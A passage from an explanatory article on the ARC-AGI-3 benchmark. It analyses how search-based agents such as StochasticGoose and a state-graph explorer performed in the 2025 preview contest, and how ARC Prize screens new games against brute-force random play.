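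A neural network can also choose which operations to try. The system in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) uses one to choose from a fixed list of basic transformations and scored 24.4% on the public evaluation, nearly twice AlexNot's result.

AlexNot solved about one in eight puzzles in a benchmark designed to resist brute force, using a search that needs little compute and no neural networks. The 2025 contest required 85% for its grand prize, and AlexNot's results give no evidence that this kind of search could solve most of the remaining puzzles.

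## The 2025 preview contest and its winner, StochasticGoose

In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize held a contest on the first ARC-AGI-3 games, and a program that searched through actions won it. Contestants could practise on three public games (ls20, vc33 and ft09), but ARC Prize based the final ranking only on three hidden games (sp80, lp85 and as66).

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* (2025) sets out the rules of the contest, which took submissions from 18 July to 10 August. ARC Prize announced the winners on 19 August. First prize was $5,000 and second prize $2,500. The contest was an informal trial of the games, software and scoring before the full benchmark, and ARC Prize kept the right to change the rules and awards during it. ARC Prize received 12 entries and tested eight of them on the hidden games. It chose the eight using their results on the public games and its own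 judgement, so that it could reject programs that seemed built only for the public games.

That judgement probably mattered for the result. Dries Smit wrote the winning program, StochasticGoose, at Tufa Labs, a small AI research lab. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), Smit recalls that the program was not even close to the top of the public ranking while the contest was running, because it was very easy to tune a program to three known games. (MLST, as the podcast is also known, discloses that Tufa Labs sponsors it.)

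Each program could take up to ten actions a second for eight hours, for a total of 288,000 actions, or 96,000 per hidden game. ARC Prize's charts of people playing the public games end at 600 actions for a whole game, although some players needed more. Programs that did their own computing ran on a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. Programs that called a commercial model over the internet could spend up to $1,000.

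The time limit restricted language models much more than small programs. A language model may need seconds to choose one action, and Rudakov and colleagues put the best language-model entry at about 4,000 actions per game. StochasticGoose took 255,964 actions in total, or about nine a second if it played for the full eight hours.

### How StochasticGoose works

Smit joined the contest with two weeks left and chose the method by ruling out others. Training a network in advance on the three public games would only have fitted it to those games. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't suit the games either. It has an agent repeat a task and gradually favour the actions that earned more reward, but in these games an agent that earns a level's reward moves on and never needs to play that level again.

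Smit next tried a method based on curiosity. A network predicts the next frame, and the agent is rewarded for actions whose results the network predicts badly, which draws it towards unexplored parts of the game. This looked promising, but Smit couldn't get it to work in two weeks. StochasticGoose uses a much cruder version of the same idea, treating an action as worth trying only if it changes the frame.

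Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* describes StochasticGoose. The program's main part is a convolutional neural network, which scans an image by applying the same small pattern detectors at every position. The program repeats the following steps.

1. Convert the frame into 16 grids of ones and zeros, one for each colour, and pass them through the network's four layers.
2. Estimate the probability that each action will change the frame. The network gives one estimate for each of the five keys and one for each of the 4,096 places to click.
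3. Pick a type of action at random, favouring those with high estimates. If the choice is a click, pick its position in the same way.
4. Take the action and compare the new frame with the old one. Label the action "yes" if the frame changed and "no" if it didn't.
5. Store the frame, the action and the label, unless the same frame and action are already in memory. To check this quickly, the program turns each pair into a hash, a short code that serves as its fingerprint.
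6. Train the network on the stored examples, so that its next estimates are better.
7. When a new level begins, empty the memory and reset the network.

The training in step 6 uses a standard measure of error called binary cross-entropy. If the network gave an action probability *p* of changing the frame, the error is

−log *p* if the frame changed, or −log(1 − *p*) if it did not.

With natural logarithms, an estimate of 50% gives an error of 0.69 whether or not the click does anything. For a click that does nothing, an estimate of 99% gives an error of 4.6 and an estimate of 1% gives 0.01. Training adjusts the network to reduce these errors. Smit added a weak second term based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the estimates are. Such terms usually keep a network's estimates from getting too close to 0% or 100% too early in training.

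Tufa Labs calls the method a simple form of reinforcement learning, but the network is trained like an ordinary image classifier, on examples with known yes-or-no labels. This gives it feedback after every action instead of only at the end of a level. StochasticGoose got a label from each of its quarter of a million actions, but the labels didn't show whether an action helped complete the level.

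Removing duplicates saves space and loses no information, because the games are deterministic. The memory holds 200,000 examples, about twice the number of actions available for one game, so it could not fill up during the contest.

### The first 350 clicks on vc33

At the start of a level, the network has no information about which places respond to a click, so in ARC Prize's replay of vc33, StochasticGoose wasted nearly 350 clicks before it found what was clickable. Random clicking would typically take about that many tries to find the first working cell if only a dozen of the 4,096 cells responded.

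The network also learned from failed clicks. It applies the same detectors everywhere, so a few failures on the black background lower its estimate for black background across the whole grid, and one success on a button raises its estimate for every button that looks similar. A program that only kept a list of dead cells would have to click each one once to rule it out.

To illustrate how much the estimates help, suppose that 40 of the 4,096 cells respond to clicks. With an untrained network that rates all cells equally, about 1% of clicks will hit one of them. Now suppose that training raises the estimate to 90% for each of the 40 working cells and lowers it to 1% for each of the others. If the program picks cells in proportion to their estimates, the working cells have a combined weight of 40 × 0.9 = 36 and the others have a combined weight of 4,056 × 0.01 = 40.6, so about 47% of clicks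 work. If the estimate for the other cells falls to 0.1%, the share rises to about 90%.

No cell ever drops to zero in this scheme, so StochasticGoose postpones unpromising clicks and does not delete them.

The learned filter can also narrow the search more than grouping cells into objects does. With 20 objects on the screen, grouping still leaves 64 million sequences of six clicks. If only four of the objects respond and the network has learned which four, 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 sequences remain. Trying these at random, each from the start of the level, would succeed after about 25,000 clicks on average, roughly a quarter of the budget for one game.

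StochasticGoose starts slowly. It has no hand-written rules for guessing which shapes might be buttons, so it has to find its first button by luck. The program built by Rudakov and colleagues has such rules and usually finished the first level of vc33 in nine actions. Smit's target was for StochasticGoose's network to choose useful actions within about a thousand steps. The 350 clicks StochasticGoose wasted on vc33 were less than half a percent of its budget of 96,000 actions.

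### What the network learned

The network learned which actions have effects, but no amount of training on these labels could have taught it the goal. In ls20, steps towards and away from the target both change the frame, so both get the label "yes". Only a step into a wall, which leaves the player in place, gets a "no". In vc33, a click that moves an object closer to its marked height gets the same label as one that moves it further away.

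StochasticGoose therefore finishes a level by drawing effective actions at random until a sequence happens to meet the winning condition. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both prize-winning programs as informed search, which tries as many actions as possible "in the hope of encountering a winning combination by chance". Smit says his solution was "basically just to brute force actions". He also points out that nothing in the program represents the idea of a maze, which even a small language model would recognise in the game ls20.

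The program also has no map of the game. It uses its memory of past frames only to train the network, not to track which situations it has already explored. If a switch turns a light on and off, every press changes the frame, so the network will keep recommending the switch. Rudakov and colleagues suggest combining a learned filter like Smit's with the kind of state graph their own program builds.

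Resetting the network at each level also has a drawback, because StochasticGoose has to relearn what the buttons do and may go through another run of useless clicks. A person would usually remember from the previous level. The reset does protect StochasticGoose from outdated estimates, for instance when an object that did nothing in the first level becomes important in the third. But reusing what one has learned is a large part of intelligence under Chollet's definition, and StochasticGoose solved each of its 18 levels as a separate problem.

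The yes-or-no label also relied on the preview games leaving the screen unchanged after an action with no effect. According to Smit, even the bar that shows how many steps remain did not move. If it had moved every time, every action would have changed the frame, so every label would have been "yes" and the network would have had nothing to learn unless Smit had told the program to ignore the bar. Smit says that ARC Prize later made the bar move after ineffective actions too.

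The podcast's host asked whether exploring in this way conflicts with Chollet's interest in how a system acquires abstractions. Smit agreed that it did for StochasticGoose, and said the only aim had been to get the highest possible result in two weeks.

### The results

In its August 2025 recap, ARC Prize gives results for seven of the eight programs it tested. The last column shows each program's total actions divided by the number of levels it finished.

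| Program | Method | Games finished | Levels finished | Score | Actions | Actions per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Random play filtered by a neural network | 2 | 18 | 12.58% | 255,964 | 14,220 |
| Blind Squirrel | Random play filtered by rules | 1 | 13 | 6.71% | 109,108 | 8,393 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Random play guided by a state graph | 0 | 12 | 3.64% | 278,158 | 23,180 |
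| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play filtered by rules | 1 | 11 | 2.24% | 39,881 | 3,626 |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 0 | 5 | 8.04% | 11,890 | 2,378 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play with language and video models | 0 | 5 | 4.37% | 7,226 | 1,445 |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, crashed often | 0 | 1 | 3.70% | 79 | 79 |

StochasticGoose, the winner, finished 18 of the 25 hidden levels (72%). ARC Prize labels the first four programs "smart random", and they finished far more levels than the three that relied on language models. Blind Squirrel also keeps a map of the situations it has seen. Rudakov and colleagues wrote Explore It Till You Solve It.

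Its score is much lower than 72% because it measures efficiency. For each finished level, ARC Prize compared the number of actions the program took with the number people needed. It combined these results into a score for each game, then averaged the scores of the three games. The human figures came from early tests, so the scores are provisional.

The game as66 has nine levels and counts for a third of the total score. If each level counts equally, finishing one as efficiently as a person earns a ninth of that third, or 3.70% of the total. Tomas Engine received exactly this score for the only level it finished. One level at a human pace was therefore worth slightly more than the 12 levels that Explore It Till You Solve It finished, which earned 3.64%.

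On the same assumption, a program that finished StochasticGoose's 18 levels at a human pace would have scored between 71% and 74%, depending on which levels they were. StochasticGoose scored about a sixth of that, while Fluxonian scored about two-fifths of what it could have earned on its five levels. The two fractions aren't directly comparable, because Fluxonian's five levels were probably among the easiest, and StochasticGoose's average includes hard levels on which any search would be slow.

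Actions per level are an even rougher guide, because the totals include actions spent on levels that a program never finished. GuidedRandomAgent used less than a sixth as many actions per level as Explore It Till You Solve It, yet scored lower. Explore It Till You Solve It used 97% of its budget, and a bug sent it into a loop, repeatedly resetting the same game. Those wasted actions raise its average in the table but did not reduce its score, which counts only completed levels.

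Fluxonian's second-best score is weak evidence that its language model understood the games. The program used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to look at frames and write Python code that chose the moves. Rudakov and colleagues gave a random agent about the same number of actions, 4,000 per game, and it finished six of the hidden levels, one more than Fluxonian. The random agent's figure is the median of five runs and Fluxonian's comes from a single run, so a difference of one level means little. Fluxonian may still have been quicker on the levels it finished, but Rudakov and colleagues don't give an efficiency score for the random agent to compare it with.

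*ARC AGI 3 Preview Competition*, by Dhana Abhiraj, describes some of the problems that language models had in Abhiraj's program, Play Zero Agent. The program first played at random and then showed a video of the game to one of Google's Gemini models, which proposed ten hypotheses about it. The program turned these into a goal. A model chose moves towards that goal one at a time, and after each move the program compared the last two frames to check whether it had reached the goal. The hypotheses and goals were often poor, and the final check worked badly because most of the models had difficulty identifying how two frames differed. StochasticGoose depends on almost the same comparison, but it only checks whether two grids of numbers are identical, which ordinary code can do instantly and without error.

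### Levels or score: how ARC Prize ranked the entries

Ranking the programs by levels and ranking them by score give different orders.

| Place | By levels finished | By score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | StochasticGoose (18) | StochasticGoose (12.58%) |
| 2 | Blind Squirrel (13) | Fluxonian (8.04%) |
| 3 | Explore It Till You Solve It (12) | Blind Squirrel (6.71%) |
| 4 | GuidedRandomAgent (11) | Play Zero Agent (4.37%) |
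| 5 | Fluxonian and Play Zero Agent (5 each) | Tomas Engine (3.70%) |
| 6 | – | Explore It Till You Solve It (3.64%) |
| 7 | Tomas Engine (1) | GuidedRandomAgent (2.24%) |

The sources are inconsistent about which ranking decided the contest. Under the original rules, contestants were to complete as many levels as possible, but "private game scores" would decide the final ranking, and the rules didn't define a score. Ties would go to the program that used fewer actions. The rules also give two different numbers of hidden games, two at the top of the page and three further down. ARC Prize later published a results page with the same title, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* (2025), which says that teams competed to complete the most levels. Rudakov and colleagues, who took part, also describe a ranking by levels, with the number of actions as a tie-breaker. The recap uses "score" for the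 efficiency percentage and doesn't say which figure decided the prizes.

The prizes followed the number of levels completed. StochasticGoose ranked first on both levels and score, but Blind Squirrel took second prize over Fluxonian with more levels and a lower score. The tie-breaker in the rules also suggests ranking by levels, because two programs can easily finish the same number of levels but would hardly ever have the same efficiency percentage to two decimal places, and that percentage already takes the number of actions into account.

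It is unclear whether ARC Prize applied the tie-breaker. Fluxonian and Play Zero Agent both finished five levels, and Play Zero Agent used fewer actions, but the recap lists Fluxonian first. Their order did not affect either of the two main prizes. ARC Prize acknowledged the confusion in the recap and said it would in future distinguish between games completed, levels completed and score, using "score" only for performance measured against people.

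The choice of measure affected what the contest appeared to show. Search programs took the first four places when ranked by levels. If the ranking had used efficiency, a language-model program would have come second with fewer than a third of StochasticGoose's levels, and the programs that came third and fourth would have been the bottom two.

### Which games were open to brute force

ARC Prize conceded in the recap that "a few game designs could be brute-forced without reasoning", but didn't say which ones. It said it would use what it had learned to make later games more resistant.

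Tests by Rudakov and colleagues suggest that the weak game was mainly as66. Their random agent finished six hidden levels with 4,000 actions per game. None of these were in lp85, where the agent finished its first level only once clicks were grouped by object. Probably at most one was in sp80, because even the full search with a state graph needed about 36,000 steps to finish that game's second level. That leaves about five levels in as66 that a program could finish by pressing keys and clicking at random. Because as66 had nine of the 25 hidden levels, its weakness could greatly affect the ranking.

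as66 was not the only game that fell to StochasticGoose, however. It finished two of the three hidden games completely, so at least one of them was lp85 or sp80. Both were much harder for random play, and sp80 was hard even for a search with a state graph, which never got past the third of its eight levels in five runs. A random agent with 4,000 actions is therefore too weak a test of whether a game can resist brute force. Smit's program had a better filter and 24 times as many actions.

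Some of the search programs also repeated actions in such long loops that the recordings of their games grew to tens of gigabytes. ARC Prize said it would add caps and a way to end such runs early.

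## Agents that map the game: Blind Squirrel and the graph explorer

Blind Squirrel, by Will Dick, and Explore It Till You Solve It (here called the graph explorer), by Rudakov and colleagues, came second and third in the preview contest. Unlike StochasticGoose, both kept track of where they had been by building a state graph as they played.

An agent with a map doesn't need to repeat experiments. StochasticGoose could keep pressing the light switch, but on a map the switch is just two points joined by two arrows, and an agent can learn nothing more from it after two presses.

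An invented level shows how both programs work. The screen has a red button, a blue button and a large grey panel. The level has five possible situations, or states. It starts in state 1, and the player wins by reaching state 5.

| State | Click red | Click blue | Click grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Go to 2 | No change | No change |
| 2 | Go to 1 | Go to 3 | No change |
| 3 | Go to 4 | Go to 2 | Go to 5 (win) |
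| 4 | Go to 3 | Level resets to 1 | No change |

The shortest solution is red, blue, grey. The player doesn't see this table and has to discover it by clicking.

### How Blind Squirrel learns from a win

According to ARC Prize, Blind Squirrel builds a state graph from frames and removes actions that change nothing or create loops. In the invented level, it would remove blue and grey in state 1, and red in state 2 because that action leads back to the start.

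Removing these actions is safe if the game is deterministic and the frame shows everything that matters, because the shortest solution never includes a click that changes nothing or returns the game to an earlier state. It can fail when a click changes something the frame doesn't show. If the grey panel needed two clicks and the first had no visible effect, Blind Squirrel would remove the panel from its options after one click and never win.

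When Blind Squirrel completes a level, it works backwards from the win and labels the states on its map with their distance from it. State 3 is one click away, states 2 and 4 are two, and state 1 is three. The program then retrains a small neural network on these labels. The network, based on ResNet18, a standard image-recognition design, ranks pairs of states and actions by how well they lead towards the next win.

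Unlike StochasticGoose's labels, these labels contain information about the goal. In state 3, for example, clicking grey wins and clicking red leads to a state two clicks from the win, so Blind Squirrel's network should learn to rank grey above red.

However, Blind Squirrel gets the labels only after a win, so it has to finish the first level by search alone. Each later level adds rules, and the actions that won one level may not help much in the next. Blind Squirrel completed 13 hidden levels, but the contest results don't show how many of those it owed to the network and how many to the map.

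### How the graph explorer reads a frame

The graph explorer has no neural network and needs no training. It processes each frame in four steps.

1. Divide the frame into single-colour objects. In games with clicks, each object counts as one possible action.
2. Find the patches that are probably status bars and mask them.
3. Sort the objects into five priority tiers according to how likely they are to be buttons, judging by their size, shape and colour. Probable status bars go into the lowest tier.
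4. Turn the masked picture into a hash, which identifies the state on the map.

The mask keeps the step counter from making old positions look new. Without it, if the invented level allowed 20 steps per attempt, its four unfinished states could appear on the map as up to 80 separate states.

A mask in the wrong place causes the opposite problem. Banwait points out in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) that stepping on a switch in ls20 can change an icon on a distant part of the screen. If the mask covered that icon, the map would record the situations before and after the switch as the same.

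The tiers are also guesses, and an object's appearance is a poor guide to what it does. Banwait built a program that guesses the roles of objects from a single frame. On 23 games not used in its development, the program reconstructed the grid perfectly, but its guesses about roles were right only 6% to 50% of the time. Those guesses covered more than whether an object was a button, so the figures don't apply directly to the graph explorer, but they do support postponing unlikely objects instead of discarding them.

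The tiers don't help with ls20, where the only actions are four arrow keys. They also follow fixed rules, so if a type of object did nothing in the first level, the graph explorer will try it just as early in the eighth.

### How the graph explorer chooses an action

For each state, the map stores the available actions and their tiers, which actions the program has tested, and where those led. It also stores the distance to the nearest state with an untested action. The program starts by allowing only top-tier actions and repeats the following rule.

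1. If the current state has an untested action in an allowed tier, choose one at random, take it and record the result.
2. If it has none, take one step along the shortest known route to a state that does.
3. If no reachable state has one, allow the next tier as well.

The graph explorer gives every distinct masked frame its own node and always heads for the nearest unfinished one. Go-Explore instead groups similar screens and picks among them partly by chance.

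Suppose the invented level's two buttons are in the top tier and its grey panel is in the second. One possible run goes like this.

| Click | State | Action | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Blue | Untested | No change |
| 2 | 1 | Red | Untested | State 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Red | Untested | State 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Red | Walking to state 2 | State 2 |
| 5 | 2 | Blue | Untested | State 3 |
| 6 | 3 | Red | Untested | State 4 |
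| 7 | 4 | Blue | Untested | Reset to state 1 |
| 8 | 1 | Red | Walking to state 3 | State 2 |
| 9 | 2 | Blue | Walking to state 3 | State 3 |
| 10 | 3 | Blue | Untested | State 2 |
| 11 | 2 | Blue | Walking to state 4 | State 3 |
| 12 | 3 | Red | Walking to state 4 | State 4 |
| 13 | 4 | Red | Untested | State 3 |
| 14 | 3 | Grey | Second tier now allowed | State 5 (win) |

After click 7, states 3 and 4 both have an untested button. The program goes to state 3 because it is two clicks away, while state 4 is three clicks away.

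The run takes 14 clicks, nine to test actions and five to move between states. The grey panel's low rating delays the win because the program first has to test both buttons in all four unfinished states.

Given enough actions, this rule will win any solvable level that is deterministic, fully visible and finite in its number of states, because it eventually tries every action in every state it can reach. It does not favour states closer to the goal, so it may try almost every other action before it finds the solution.

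### What the map added to random play

Rudakov and colleagues measured each part's contribution by adding the parts one at a time to a random agent. Each version had 4,000 actions per game, and the results are medians of five runs. The random agent solved nine levels across the six games, and the full method solved 19, including ten on the hidden games.

Different parts of the method produced the gain in different games. On vc33 and ft09, the whole gain came from grouping clicks by object, and the map added no levels at this budget.

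The map made a clearer difference on as66. Before adding it, Rudakov and colleagues tested an agent that preferred untested actions in its current state but didn't go to other states to find them. That agent solved four levels, slightly fewer than the version without the preference. The full method solved seven. A likely reason is that the preference doesn't help once the agent has tested every action in its current state, and without a map it can only wander until it reaches a state with untested actions.

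Rudakov and colleagues also ran the full method for the contest's eight hours, or up to 96,000 actions per game. The table's last column counts the levels the program solved in at least three of five runs.

| Game | Set | Levels in game | Solved with 4,000 actions | Solved in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vc33 | Public | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| ft09 | Public | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| ls20 | Public | 8 | 2 | 2 |
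| as66 | Hidden | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| lp85 | Hidden | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| sp80 | Hidden | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 52 | 19 | 29 |

Rudakov and colleagues report a slightly higher total, a median of 30 of the 52 levels (16 hidden and 14 public). But according to their per-level results, no run could have solved more than 13 public levels. The discrepancy may come from ft09, where they describe the difficulty as starting at level 6 but their per-level results show no success after level 3. With either total, taking 24 times as many actions solved only ten or eleven more levels.

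### The reset bug

In the official contest run, the graph explorer solved 12 hidden levels, compared with a median of 16 in the later runs. Rudakov and colleagues trace the difference to a bug that kept the program from marking an action as tested if that action reset the level.

In the invented level, clicking blue in state 4 resets the level, so with the bug that click always looks untested. Once the program has tested every other button, this click is the only one left in the top tier. The program clicks red, blue and red to reach state 4, then clicks blue, which returns it to state 1 with the same click still to test. It repeats these four clicks until the budget runs out, so it never allows the second tier and never tries the grey panel.

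In every later run, the graph explorer finished all nine levels of as66, although it had not finished any game in the contest. A total of 16 levels would have beaten Blind Squirrel's 13 for second place. However, the conditions were different from the contest's, because the researchers could by then run the formerly hidden games themselves.

### Where the search breaks down

The next table gives the median number of steps the graph explorer took on each level in the eight-hour runs, counting only the runs that solved the level. If some runs failed, the number of successful runs out of five follows in brackets.

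| Level | vc33 | ft09 | ls20 | as66 | lp85 | sp80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 125 | 124 | 39 | 143 | 227 |
| 2 | 7 | 177 | 3,200 | 44 | 2,900 | 36,000 |
| 3 | 36 | 20,000 | Never | 123 | 17,000 | 39,000 (2) |
| 4 | 321 | Never | Never | 99 | 1,600 | Never |
| 5 | 287 | Never | Never | 2,200 | 4,600 (4) | Never |
| 6 | 69,000 (4) | Never | Never | 1,300 | 13,000 (2) | Never |
| 7 | 4,700 (4) | Never | Never | 363 | 335 (2) | Never |
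| 8 | 917 (4) | Never | Never | 1,300 | 9,900 (1) | Never |
| 9 | Never | Never | – | 3,400 | – | – |
| 10 | – | Never | – | – | – | – |

The number of steps often jumps from one level to the next. Level 6 of vc33 took about a hundred times as many steps as the first five levels together. In sp80, the median number of steps rises about 160-fold from the first level to the second.

The third level of ls20, where the symbol's colour multiplies the number of states, is the clearest case of a level that was too large. None of the five runs solved it, although even the slowest finished the first two levels in about 5,000 steps and had roughly 90,000 left for the third. On ft09, the program reached the fourth level with about 70,000 steps left and also failed there in every run.

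Other entries marked "Never" are weaker evidence, because the levels come in a fixed order and share one budget. By the time the graph explorer reached level 9 of vc33, it had typically used about 75,000 of its 96,000 steps, most of them on level 6. It might have solved level 9 with a full budget. The later levels of lp85 have low success rates partly because earlier ones could take many steps, and one run spent 82,000 steps on level 3.

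The results also depend heavily on luck, because the program chooses randomly among untested actions. The second level of lp85 took between 1,100 and 32,000 steps. The medians for such levels are rough because they come from only five runs.

At the other extreme, as66 took about 9,000 steps to finish, less than a tenth of the budget, and accounted for more than half of the program's 16 hidden levels.

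### Determinism and hidden information

The graph explorer tests each action only once in each state, so one misleading result can keep it from reaching the rest of a level. Suppose the red button in the invented level worked only half the time. If the first click on it in state 1 did nothing, the program would record that red has no effect there. Every route to the win starts with that click, so the program would never leave state 1.

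Hidden information causes a similar problem. If states 2 and 3 looked identical and the program clicked the grey panel in state 2 first, it would record that the panel does nothing and never click it in state 3, where clicking it wins.

Rudakov and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail in games with random effects or hidden information. It never reached the last level of ls20, which is partly hidden. ARC Prize's developers can avoid the problem when they map their own games because their software, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, identifies each state by both the frame and the game's hidden data. Contestants' programs can't do this because they receive only the frame.

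### The comparison with a language model

Rudakov and colleagues set the limit of 4,000 actions in the component test to match Fluxonian, the contest entry that used GPT-4.1 to write code. On the hidden games, Fluxonian solved five levels, the random agent solved six, and the graph explorer solved ten.

The graph explorer's lead, unlike the random agent's lead of one level, is large enough to suggest that it was better at finishing levels with the same number of actions. But Fluxonian's result comes from a single official run, which the researchers did not repeat because of the cost. The comparison also leaves out more than half of the preview's levels, because Fluxonian has no published results on the public games. And it does not measure efficiency, on which Fluxonian scored higher in the contest.

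Rudakov and colleagues conclude that structured exploration is a more reliable basis for interactive reasoning than a language model alone. Their evidence supports this for one system from 2025, but a later test of a similar search rule had the opposite result. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) used Coin Collector, a text game in which the player explores a map of rooms. One baseline program always took the shortest known route to the nearest room it had seen but not visited. It needed more attempts to finish than every language-model method in the comparison. The language models may have benefited from knowing how rooms are usually connected, which is the sort of everyday knowledge ARC-AGI-3 is designed to exclude.

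The format in which a language model receives the frame can matter as much as how well it plans. In October 2026, Banwait tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of ls20, once with each way of presenting the game. Given the frame as a grid of numbers, the model failed after 200 to 300 actions. Given a picture of the same frame, it needed 12 to 24. When it also had a description of the layout and could write code to search for a route, it needed six actions, compared with about ten for a person. The graph explorer's median for the first level of the preview version was 124 actions.

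Language-model agents have also improved greatly since the preview contest. By November 2026, four agents listed by Banwait had scored between 95.5% and 100% on the public games of the full benchmark.

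## Screening new games against random play

ARC Prize wanted the full benchmark, released in March 2026, to resist search better than the preview had. It set up its own game studio, which needed eleven developers, foundation president Gregory Kamradt recalls in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. Each game began as a half-page description for colleagues to criticise. The developer then built a prototype for the team to play, and then people new to the game tried to beat it. Automated checks throughout the process looked for bugs and for games that a player could win by luck. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on people, and the benchmark contains 135 games.

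### The design rules

Every game must have several mechanics, or rules about how its objects behave. The studio avoids games that repeat one mechanic on ever larger boards, even though enlarging the board is the easiest way to make search harder. A larger board of switches, for example, has far more arrangements, but someone who understood the small board would learn nothing new from the larger one.

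Difficulty has to come from combining mechanics. Later levels require the player to put together what earlier ones taught, as when ls20 adds colour to shape. This often enlarges the state graph too, but not in the late levels of vc33.

The opening level stays easy because it serves as a tutorial, and the designers tolerate lucky wins there.

Each game must also be new compared with existing video games and the rest of the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test in which two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

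Two games with separate solutions of 200 lines each fail the test if a joint program needs 200 lines or fewer. If the solutions share 60% of their logic, a joint program needs about 120 shared lines plus 80 for each game, or 280 in total. That is only 30% shorter than the combined 400 lines, so both games pass. When the two solutions are equally long, the games fail only if the joint program is as short as either solution alone, so the test catches little besides near-copies.

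Novelty mainly hurts programs that carry over knowledge from earlier games, such as a library of known solutions, and has much less effect on a search that starts from nothing. StochasticGoose discarded what it had learned at every new level, so unfamiliar games put it at little disadvantage.

### Random runs and state graphs

In the shortest automated check, a program plays a new game at random for up to 50,000 steps, and the game fails if the program beats any level. A longer check runs for 1,000,000 steps, and the game fails if the program beats any level after the first. At the engine's minimum speed of 1,000 frames a second, the longer check takes about 17 minutes.

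*ARC-AGI-3* doesn't specify whether the long run starts at the first level or directly at each later level. A random player that starts at the first level may spend most of its steps there, and any level it never reaches would pass by default.

Another million-step run covers all levels and is used mainly to find crashes and faulty frames. Finally, ARC Prize replays recordings of won and lost games to confirm that the same actions still produce the same results. This check makes the games reliable for researchers, but it also guarantees the determinism that search programs depend on.

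ARC Prize then maps individual levels as graphs of game states. Starting from a level's opening position, its software tries the valid actions in each state, merges routes that lead to the same state, and marks the wins. It stops when it has tried every valid action in every state it can reach, or when it hits a limit on steps, time or graph size.

A complete graph gives the exact chance that a random player will win. The usual method assigns 1 to a win and 0 to a loss, and makes the value of every other state the average of the values its actions lead to. The invented level from the discussion of Blind Squirrel makes a small example. Its three buttons are equally likely, and the reset in state 4 counts here as a lost attempt. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance of winning from state 1, and so on, then

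*p*<sub>1</sub> = (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>) / 3

*p*<sub>2</sub> = (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub>) / 3

*p*<sub>3</sub> = (*p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>4</sub> + 1) / 3

*p*<sub>4</sub> = (*p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>4</sub> + 0) / 3

A random player's probability of winning is 2/3 from each of the first three states and 1/3 from state 4, so a random player wins two attempts in three. A limit on the number of clicks would lower this win rate.

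Many levels have too many states to map completely, so the software can only give bounds on a random player's chance of winning them. Suppose a random player wins within the mapped part once in 50,000 attempts and leaves it once in 20,000. The chance of winning is at least 1 in 50,000, if every attempt that leaves the map fails, and at most 7 in 100,000, or about 1 in 14,300, if every one succeeds. When the map covers only a small part of the level, random players leave it often, and the upper bound becomes too high to be useful.

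### What a limit of one in 10,000 allows

ARC Prize accepts a level only if a random player wins it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. A random player wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts, about 28 times the allowed rate, so the limit presumably doesn't apply to opening levels.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one win in *n* independent attempts is

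1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Attempts | At least one win, *p* = 1/355 | At least one win, *p* = 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 25% | 1.0% |
| 355 | 63% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The 63% figure appears twice because, when *p* is small, a player who makes 1/*p* attempts always has roughly that chance of winning at least once. About 37% of such players will have no win.

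The protection the limit gives depends on the length of an attempt. If an attempt lasts 100 actions, the 96,000 actions that each program had per game in the preview contest allow 960 attempts, and blind random play beats a level exactly at the limit about 9% of the time. The million-step run allows 10,000 attempts but would still fail to detect such a level 37% of the time, which is a good reason to calculate the chance from a graph as well.

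The limit applies to each level separately, and a player who wins a level does not have to win it again. A random player would therefore need an average of 60,000 attempts to finish a game with six levels at the limit, or 6 million actions at 100 per attempt. That would take about a week at the preview's ten actions a second, but 50 minutes for a developer running a local copy of the game at 2,000 frames a second.

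### Filters and maps change the odds

All these figures assume a player who chooses at random among the available actions. The leading programs in the preview contest used filters or maps, and either can let a program quickly finish a level that easily passed the screening.

A level might require the player to click three particular objects in order, with a reset after every three clicks. Each object covers 16 of the 4,096 cells, so a random click hits the right one with probability 1/256, and three random clicks win the level with probability 1/256<sup>3</sup>, or about 1 in 16.8 million. This is nearly 1,700 times rarer than the limit allows. The million-step run would have about a 2% chance of winning the level.

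| Where the program clicks | Chance per attempt | Average clicks to win | At least one win in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cell | 1 in 16.8 million | 50 million | 0.006% |
| Any of 20 objects | 1 in 8,000 | 24,000 | 12% |
| Only the four objects that respond | 1 in 64 | 192 | Almost 100% |

Grouping the cells into objects is enough on its own to put the level over the limit. A program that has also learned which four objects respond needs fewer than 200 clicks on average, not counting the clicks it spent learning. The gain grows with the length of the solution because the filter improves the odds at every click. Here it makes each click 64 times more likely to be right, so the odds over three clicks improve by a factor of 64<sup>3</sup>, or about 262,000.

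A filter helps little in a game with only four arrow keys, but a map can help greatly. For example, a game might have a path of twelve steps where one of the four keys leads forward at each step and the other three return the player to the start. A random attempt has a 1 in 4<sup>12</sup> chance of success, which is again 1 in 16.8 million. A program with a map records the right key for every step it has passed. At worst, it tries three wrong keys at each step and walks back after each one, which takes at most 246 actions in total.

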